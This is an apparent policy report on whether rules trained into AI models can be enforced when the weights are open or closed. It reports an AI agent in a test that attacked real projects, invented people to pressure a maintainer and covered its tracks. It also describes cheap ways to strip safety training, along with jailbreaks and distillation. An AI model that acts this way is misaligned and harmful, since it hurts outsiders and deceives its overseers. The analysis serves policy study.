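# Open and Proprietary AI Models: Whether Norms and Registration Requirements Built into a Model Can Be Enforced

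## What is a norm built into a model, and what changes when the weights are public?

A norm built into an AI model is a rule that the system should follow no matter who uses it. Typical examples are refusing to help with a cyberattack, marking pictures as machine-made, and telling people they are talking to a machine. A stricter rule would let a model or an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as buying things or sending messages) operate only if somebody has registered it with an authority.

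Enforcing a norm means preventing a breach, or detecting one and imposing a consequence. For AI models, the chances of doing either depend a good deal on who holds the model's file. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish it, so anyone with the right hardware can run a private copy and change it. People argue about "open" and "closed" AI on grounds of competition, research and national security, but the choice also determines which rules a user can remove.

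### Weights, training and access

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have trillions of them. To set the weights, training software has the model predict a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Further training of a finished model is called fine-tuning. It works the same way as the original training but needs far less data and computing power, and it is mathematically the same whether the developer or a stranger does it.

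People use a model either as a service or as a download. With a service, the user sends text to the developer's computers and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on those computers. Some models are available both ways. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, sells access to its V4.1-Flash model and also offers the weights to everyone on the download site Hugging Face, under the permissive MIT licence, with the few lines of code needed to start a private copy.

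An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says and whatever else the developer holds back. An open-source model must also come with its code and information about its data, and people must be legally free to use, study, change and share it. The weights of a proprietary, or closed, model stay with its developer or hosts the developer has chosen, and everyone else uses the model as a service.

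Writers often say "open source" when they mean "open weight". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) objects that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Lv (2026) reported the release as open source in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The licence, however, requires certain service businesses with revenue above $20 million in twelve months to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. Willison (2026) praised Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

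Some arrangements fall between open and closed. A developer can keep the weights and sell fine-tuning as a service, so that customers change the model's behaviour without receiving a copy. It can also release a model in stages, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer gives partial access first, watches for unexpected uses, and can still change its plans before publishing the weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, reject the open/closed binary altogether. They split an AI system into eight components, among them data, source code, weights, system prompts and operational control, and each can be more or less open. They also object that policymakers look almost exclusively at the weights. That seems fair in general, but the weights do deserve most of the attention for enforcement,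 because whoever has them can replace the developer's prompts, filters and records with their own.

### Where a norm can sit

A developer can put a norm such as "tell people you are an AI" in any of at least seven places. The differences between these places are clearest when someone wants to break the norm. Suppose a company runs a companionship app and wants its chatbot, Anna, to pass for a human. It can build Anna on downloaded weights or on a closed service.

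The earliest place to build in the norm is the training data. The developer could remove text in which machines pose as people, or add thousands of conversations in which an assistant admits what it is. A company with the weights cannot undo that training, but it can add its own, using conversations in which Anna says she has a flat and a sister. Filtering would probably not have protected much anyway, because claiming to be human takes no rare knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out whole fields of science can build durable safeguards, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. On a closed service, the company can add training only if the developer sells fine-tuning, and the developer can then inspect the company's examples first.

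The most familiar place to build in a norm is the model's trained behaviour. The developer rewards the answer "I'm an AI" until the model gives it reliably, but anyone with the weights can remove the habit by fine-tuning. A customer of a closed service can only write prompts. They can tell the model to play a character who never breaks role, or look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the training. Either may work until the developer notices and retrains the model.

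Chatbots also run on standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, which the software puts before every conversation. A company that runs an open model on its own machine writes the whole prompt, so it can delete a line about honesty. A closed service may also let customers write a prompt, but the developer can put its own rules ahead of theirs.

External filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. One could block any reply containing "I'm a real person". Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for users who have the model, since they can choose not to run them. A closed service runs the filter on its own computers, so the developer decides whether it is on. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing bodies, used US closed models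 with these system-level safeguards switched off to see the full extent of what the models could do, but the public gets the same models with the safeguards on.

Even so, keeping the weights closed is not enough to enforce this particular norm. The developer controls the text that leaves its servers but not what appears on a user's phone. Anna's owner can write a short script that deletes "as an AI" from every reply before the user sees it.

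Output marks are meant for a detector that checks the text later. A mark may be a label attached to a file, or a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The software that generates the text usually adds the watermark, so a company running its own copy of the model can leave it out. A customer of a closed model receives text that is already marked, and has to paraphrase it or strip the label to remove the mark.

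A licence can also require disclosure, but it doesn't change the model itself, so the developer has to discover a breach and then pursue it. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use although the licence explicitly forbade it. A closed service's terms of use may contain the same requirement, but its developer handles the traffic and can close the user's account.

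The remaining method is the identity credential, a signed digital statement that an agent is software and that a named company answers for it. The agent shows it to a website or to another agent. Having the weights helps least here, because Anna's owner can leave the credential off but cannot forge one, as long as the signing key is not part of the download. A platform that requires credentials can turn Anna away, and a duty to register agents could rely on the same check. But Anna can still sign up as a person on any platform that doesn't require people to prove who they are. A customer of a closed service can do the same by pasting the model's replies into an ordinary account.

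### The four powers a developer gives up

Where the closed service enforces rules better in these cases, it is mostly because the developer is still involved while the model runs. The developer can monitor use, and so find out that Anna exists, and can refuse service to Anna's owner. It can also correct the model by retraining it or tightening a filter once somebody has found a way around a rule, or withdraw the model altogether.

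The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British half of the Kimi K3 study, named the same four options in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems where they can't be monitored.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last two powers with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the model.

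DeepSeek both publishes its models' weights and runs the models as a service. In September 2026 it retired V4-Flash on its own service and announced that requests for the larger V4-Pro would go to the newer V4.1-Flash. Its customers got a different model whether or not they had asked for one, while anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro's weights could keep using it. So the four powers belong to whoever runs the model for other people, and with an open-weight model that can be many companies. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Each provider can monitor and refuse its own customers, but a customer refused by one can try another, or rent hardware to run the model.

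Many users want to run a model privately, without sending data back to the provider, and to know that the provider cannot change or discontinue a model they depend on. AISI counts both among the benefits of open-weight models.

### An older form of the argument

The link between openness and enforcement predates language models, and Lessig (1999) explained it for internet software in *The Limits in Open Code*. By then, legal scholars had largely accepted that software regulates behaviour. For example, a browser that lets people refuse cookies gives them more privacy than one that does not. A smart government would therefore regulate the code instead of regulating people directly, by telling the companies that write the code to build in the government's rules.

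Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, argued that a government's ability to enforce a rule through software depends on who controls the code. If a company ships a program without its source code (the version programmers can read), users will have trouble finding the rule and more trouble removing it. If the source is open, programmers can see the rule, and anyone who dislikes it can replace the module containing it.

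His example was a request from the French government, which wanted Netscape to alter SSL, the protocol that encrypted traffic between browsers and websites, so that the transactions could be decrypted. Netscape had already handed its browser's source code to the open Mozilla project. It could have written a French version, Lessig pointed out, but users had no reason to adopt it. (SSL was also an open standard that Netscape did not control, as he conceded in a footnote.)

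He thought governments could still regulate a great deal, even with open software, if most people online carried digital certificates that proved facts about them. The reason is much the same as why credentials were the one obstacle Anna's owner could not remove with a download. He also saw some benefit in the loss of government power, and compared open code to the separation of powers, as a check on how far the state can reach.

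Almost all of the French browser case also applies to models. A government can order a developer to train a disclosure rule into a model, and the developer can comply, but anyone who has a copy of the model decides which version to run.

Lessig's programmers looked at the code, found the rule and replaced it. Nobody can find a rule such as "admit you are an AI" by reading a model's weights, because the behaviour is a tendency that arises from a great many numbers. Users can still change that tendency by supplying examples of the behaviour they want, from which fine-tuning software calculates which numbers to change. Weights are closer to what Lessig called object code, which a computer can read but which looks like gibberish to a person, except that weights are easy to edit.

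A user can train away a rule that shows up in ordinary conversation but cannot easily be sure that nothing else is hidden in the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass between many people, any of whom might add a backdoor. Norms can also disappear by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the damage.

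The analogy also understates how closed a closed model is, because the model's weights never reach the customer's computer. The closed programs of 1999 ran on that computer, where a determined hacker could take them apart.

### How capable the downloadable models are

This matters because open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has 552 billion. Moonshot has since published a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

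*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a composite index. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* is more pessimistic about the Chinese models. It cites another index from the company that publishes the composite index, on which the closed leader scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. It also reports that tighter export controls and obstacles to copying Western models could increase the lag to nine months.

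In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who simply asked again.

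Kimi K3, released later that month, did better than GLM-5.2. In the joint British and American tests, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated corporate break-in, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and it finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the open-weight lag in cyber ability at six to seven months as of October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. If these estimates are roughly right, a norm that works only because the weights are closed covers a given level of ability for about three to nine months before people can download a comparable model.

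## How far can norms be enforced when a model is proprietary?

Since 2025, companies with closed models have used all four powers (withdrawal, correction, monitoring and refusal of service), in some cases on models used by hundreds of millions of people. They have usually acted quickly but have had more difficulty targeting their actions accurately.

### Withdrawing a model

The most drastic withdrawal so far went against the developer's wishes. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including the company's own foreign staff,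 according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let a set of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

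The government wanted to shut out some users, but the company could only do that by withdrawing the model from everyone. A rule that only registered people may use a model would run into the same difficulty, because keeping the weights closed lets a company control access but doesn't let it identify its users.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but if it is right, the order took a product off the market while leaving the same ability widely available.

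Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a small AI system that acts as an external filter. Anthropic trained it to recognise the technique in the Amazon report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also increases the number of harmless requests blocked during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, for how many tasks, how much work an attacker must do and how easily others could find the method.

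The order's legal basis is doubtful. The government did not publish the order, though Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that a US official confirmed its existence. Bloomberg News saw a copy of the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

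Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a certain activity. The department has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that export laws govern transfers of sensitive technology, while this order reached people who merely used a model. People who chat with Fable 5 receive its text but not its weights.

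The government's reason for singling out Anthropic was also unclear. Just Security reports speculation that it targeted the company deliberately, since the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that, when the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". But no export control had covered the model before 12 June, so it is hard to say what standard it had failed or later met. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute.

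### Correcting a model

OpenAI's reversal of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 was smaller and went better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear that the model was flattering people, feeding their anger and urging them into impulsive actions. This broke a norm in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

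Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to receive the changes.

OpenAI acknowledged in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it would have no such remedy for them. It could publish a better version, but people would have to choose to switch, and those who liked the fault would have the least reason to do so.

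The speed of the GPT-4o rollback depended on somebody noticing the model's sycophancy, which OpenAI had missed before launch. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but a small trial group seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

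OpenAI had caused the breach itself. Its central control spread the breach to everyone and later allowed the company to undo the damage.

### Watching for misuse and closing accounts

Monitoring and refusal of service usually go together, because a company has to find misuse before it can ban the customer responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm.

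In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, planned at a military research institute. The changes could help vaccine research or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. They banned the accounts and shared their findings with the authorities and other AI companies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could disclose this partly because it runs Claude as a closed system.

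The platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using accounts under new identities. The operator also changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic's ban therefore hindered the platform, perhaps seriously, but did not end the research.

The safeguards achieved more in another case, on bird flu. They blocked the work on Anthropic's stronger models, leaving the researcher with two of its weakest, which the company judges gave mainly clerical help. In two further cases, on venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, whereas this research was on new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned those accounts for evading its regional restrictions, which are much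 easier to enforce because a company can find out roughly where a customer is but can seldom establish what a scientist intends.

Anthropic concludes that filters alone are not enough and that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to verified users. It also wants to keep enough data to spot misuse. Some of the chikungunya platform's traffic had passed through a service that stored no records of its content. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, a policy it admits has hurt it with customers.

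The September disclosure also describes a real counterpart to Anna, the imaginary chatbot that passes for human. An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and contained no sign of the business behind it. The model's training did not enforce the norm in this case, and Anthropic enforced it by banning the studio's accounts only after thousands of people had been deceived.

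Sometimes a ban comes too late to affect the finished product. One subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to design and program a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. It runs on the agency's premises with local AI models, so Anthropic could end Claude's help with the engineering but could not stop the surveillance.

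Such investigations are a tiny part of Anthropic's enforcement. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, or roughly one in ten. The number of bans is a poor measure of how many people Anthropic has stopped, because one operator may run thousands of accounts under false names. The successful appeals show that a company with the power to refuse service will also refuse some people who have broken no rule.

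### Other ways past a closed model's rules

People keep finding prompts that get past safeguards, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. If a developer sells fine-tuning, customers may be able to train the safeguards away without having the weights, as several studies cited by Casper and colleagues have found. Anyone who steals the weights is in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model.

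Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model can gain much of the existing model's ability without its safeguards. Since February 2026 Anthropic has attributed unauthorised distillation campaigns to seven laboratories in China, among them Moonshot and DeepSeek, which publish the weights of their own models. Distillation can therefore move abilities from a closed model into one that anybody can download, which shortens the time during which keeping weights closed makes a difference. Safeguards can slow this down. Researchers at Zhipu, another of the seven, gave up trying to extract Fable 5's hacking skills after its safeguards spoiled the results, but then turned to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's model.

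### When the model itself breaks the rule

In all these cases a person was working against the norm or a developer had made a mistake in training. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw models break rules without anybody asking them to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

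AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

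AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers that developers use on their public models. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a public model would do this. It is much better evidence of how well training restrains a model, because training was the main safeguard left once the classifiers were off.

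AISI's researchers later replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling the model its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

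Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI saw similar problems in models from other companies. A developer evidently cannot establish that a model will follow a norm by asking whether it understands the norm.

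The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through the anonymity network Tor. AISI stopped every run within an hour of that alert. It could have done the same with an open-weight model, because it controlled the machines on which the agents were working. The closed weights did, however, let Anthropic decide who could use Mythos 5 and with which safeguards. For this test, Anthropic had allowed a trusted partner to turn some of those safeguards off.

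Closed weights give someone the power to enforce a norm, but they do not ensure that the norm is sound, that the model will obey it, or that whoever holds the power will use it in time. They also do not settle who should hold that power. For 18 days in June, the Commerce Department decided, under an order it had not published, who could use Fable 5.

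## Do trained rules survive when anyone can change the weights?

Trained rules usually don't survive in an open-weight model if someone wants to remove them, because changing the weights has become cheap and quick. But many people never change them, so a rule that anyone could remove may still apply in most conversations.

### Why refusals and filters fail differently

Developers usually teach a model to refuse certain requests late in training, after it has learned chemistry, programming and much else from an enormous amount of text. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a request for malware but leaves in place the programming knowledge needed to write it. If further training stops the refusals, the model can use that knowledge to answer the request.

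Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the idea, suggested above, that refusal is a thin cover over a neutral model. Refusal training adjusts the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate layer to remove. The model wasn't neutral before refusal training either, because its original training text already reflected the norms and omissions of its sources. Lin describes one model's political refusals as "substantial but partly editable", which seems about right for refusals in general.

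Undoing a model's safety training takes little effort. Some researchers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge instead of just declining to share it, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can restore that knowledge, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites similar results for ordinary refusals. One team removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Another needed 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card. The altered models remained about as good at general tasks as before. Developers are working on safeguards that are harder to undo, with mixed results so far.

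Filters are easier to remove than trained rules because they are not part of the weights. Even when a developer publishes a filter alongside the model, users can leave it out without retraining the model.

A downloaded open-weight model comes without the filters that run on a company's own servers, but its trained refusals keep working until somebody changes the weights. A careless user will therefore usually still have the refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model the safeguards "are gone", which is true of the filters but too sweeping for trained refusals.

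### The evidence on altered models

In May 2026 the Financial Times used freely available software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* in The Irish Times. The Financial Times ran its tests with Alice, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Altered models answered questions about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and Meta declined to comment.

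The test showed how easily a model can be made to comply, though its answers may still be wrong. Sokhansanj measured compliance more systematically, putting 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%, counting partial compliance. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters were as compliant as others five times their size, so people don't need a large machine to run a model that rarely refuses.

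Altered models are also easy to find. Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by one popular method in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July, based on a few common labels. Sokhansanj found more, 8,608, as early as September 2025, probably because his search terms were broader and included "roleplay".

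These counts show that supply has grown quickly, but they are a poor measure of how much people use these models. They depend on how uploaders name their models. One account held 1,593 of the entries Sokhansanj found, and several of the busiest accounts seem to specialise in converting models to other formats, so one altered model may be counted more than once.

Download counts are only a little more informative, and they can't be converted into a number of users. The altered models in Sokhansanj's study were downloaded 43.1 million times in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine may download it again each time, which inflates the total. But people can also share copies privately, which the total leaves out, and figures were missing for about a tenth of the entries.

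Finding out what people do with the models is even harder, because the models run on private computers and work offline. WXXI News had only anecdotes. Several people on X said they used altered models to make pornography. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a crime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for the same kind of software that the Financial Times had tested.

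There are also legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. Police can use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack, and security researchers often need to examine malicious code. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, CBS News reports, safeguards on closed models blocked the company's investigation because it resembled an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A tenfold rise in altered models therefore doesn't show that harm has risen tenfold.

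### DeepSeek R1 and the rule from Beijing

Some trained rules serve political aims rather than safety. China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values" and give accurate answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the political requirement tends to take priority when the two conflict. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users soon noticed that it avoided subjects such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

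Lin explains that DeepSeek enforces the rule in its own app with server filters that monitor conversations and interrupt or overwrite replies on sensitive topics. People who downloaded R1 did not get those filters, but DeepSeek had also trained the rule into the model's weights.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, measured how thoroughly R1 censors sensitive topics. They asked it 30 questions on each of 96 topics, and for 66 of them it censored every answer. They also collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as unsafe. R1 seldom refused these prompts outright, and in 97% of cases it gave a stock reply favourable to China. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

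The rule was weaker in some other languages, even before anyone changed the weights. When the researchers translated the same prompts, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

In February 2025 the American AI company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. Human experts had identified about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity gathered 40,000 user prompts about these topics and fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to them, including the reasoning behind each answer. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose exactly where the answers came from.

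Perplexity tested both versions on about 1,000 sensitive prompts. The original censored around 85% of them, and R1 1776 censored none. The retraining barely affected the model's other abilities. Its scores on three language and maths tests moved by a few tenths of a percentage point, and its score on a harder maths competition fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" on *R1 1776*, the download page for the new weights.

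Independent researchers confirmed most of this. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when they ran all 10,030 prompts through R1 1776. But they also got the original R1 to answer most of the same questions, and two AI judges compared the two models' answers for accuracy. The judges rated the original's answers more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of comparisons. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The original model evidently contained much of the information it had not given, and Perplexity's replacement answers were not always an improvement.

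The other reservation is that the removal may have been incomplete. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters, searching for topics the model would avoid rather than using a fixed list of questions. The uncompressed version was largely free of refusals in line with Communist Party positions, but they returned in a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without erasing all of it, so a person who downloads an altered model can't be sure which old rules remain.

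Adding a rule is about as easy as removing one. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model from Alibaba, another Chinese developer, on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed. But the censorship also spread to sensitive topics that the 30 examples had not covered.

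Many people who welcomed R1 1776 would be alarmed by the Financial Times test, though both involved removing a rule that the developer had trained into a model. Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global" censorship, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon, which most developers share, from "local" censorship, which reflects the policy of one developer or government. The distinction helps people judge whether a rule should survive, but it doesn't make a better rule harder to remove. If a democratic parliament ordered developers to train a rule into their open-weight models, people could remove it as Perplexity removed Beijing's.

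The developer of the software in the Financial Times test makes a political argument for removing rules. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable for AI models to say. That complaint is more persuasive when a model refuses questions about Tiananmen than when it refuses questions about explosives, but people can use software that removes refusals for either purpose.

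R1 1776 did not affect DeepSeek's own app, where the company still controlled both the model and the filters. China's rule stopped being effective only when someone other than DeepSeek ran an altered copy of the model.

### How much the default still matters

Most people probably never change a model's trained rules, even when open weights allow it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but are still concerned about highly motivated malicious users.

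The point about skill is getting weaker, because a user can now download a model that someone else has already altered. The point about incentive is stronger and has some evidence behind it. Sokhansanj found only one altered model among the 529 offered on the marketplace OpenRouter in October 2025, so people who use open-weight models through such a service will nearly always get one with its trained rules intact.

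*Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly accessible computers on which people were running open models themselves. The same three model families, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, were the most common by every count. At least 201 of the computers, about one in 870, had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

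That figure is a minimum, since the researchers saw only the instructions that were visible on the machines. They also counted altered copies of Llama as Llama. The scan is therefore good evidence that a few developers' decisions reach a great many computers, but much weaker evidence that the owners left the trained rules unchanged.

All this helps most when the norm concerns what a model tells the public on average, as with political slant. Somebody who uses the unaltered R1 to write a school essay on Taiwan will get Beijing's version and may not realise there is another. People who know they want R1 1776 can download it, and its download page shows 57,030 downloads in a month. But China can benefit from the default without influencing every user. Likewise, a developer that trains its model to be even-handed doesn't need every copy to stay that way.

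The duty to admit to being a machine is a harder case. If most companies leave a model's honesty training alone, most people who ask will get a true answer. But the owner of the imaginary chatbot Anna makes money from the deception and has good reason to train the honesty away. The default works for companies that don't want to deceive anyone, but it doesn't protect the people Anna talks to. A rule that an agent must not act unless registered would have the same problem if it existed only in the model's training, because it would mostly bind operators who meant to register anyway.

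Refusing to help with violence falls somewhere in between. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska, told NPR that some altered models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and he worries about the effect on isolated people. An ordinary model's refusal could matter to an angry, impulsive person who would not look for another model, but it will not stop someone who has already decided to carry out an attack.

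Some harms take only a few violators. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that altered open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Each offender can produce many images, and the victims are harmed even if most people use the same model for something else. One capable group could also harm thousands of people with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks.

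For norms like these, the time it takes the first determined person to get an altered copy matters most, and it may be very short. The developer of the removal software told the Financial Times he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

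## Can a norm be made hard to remove before release?

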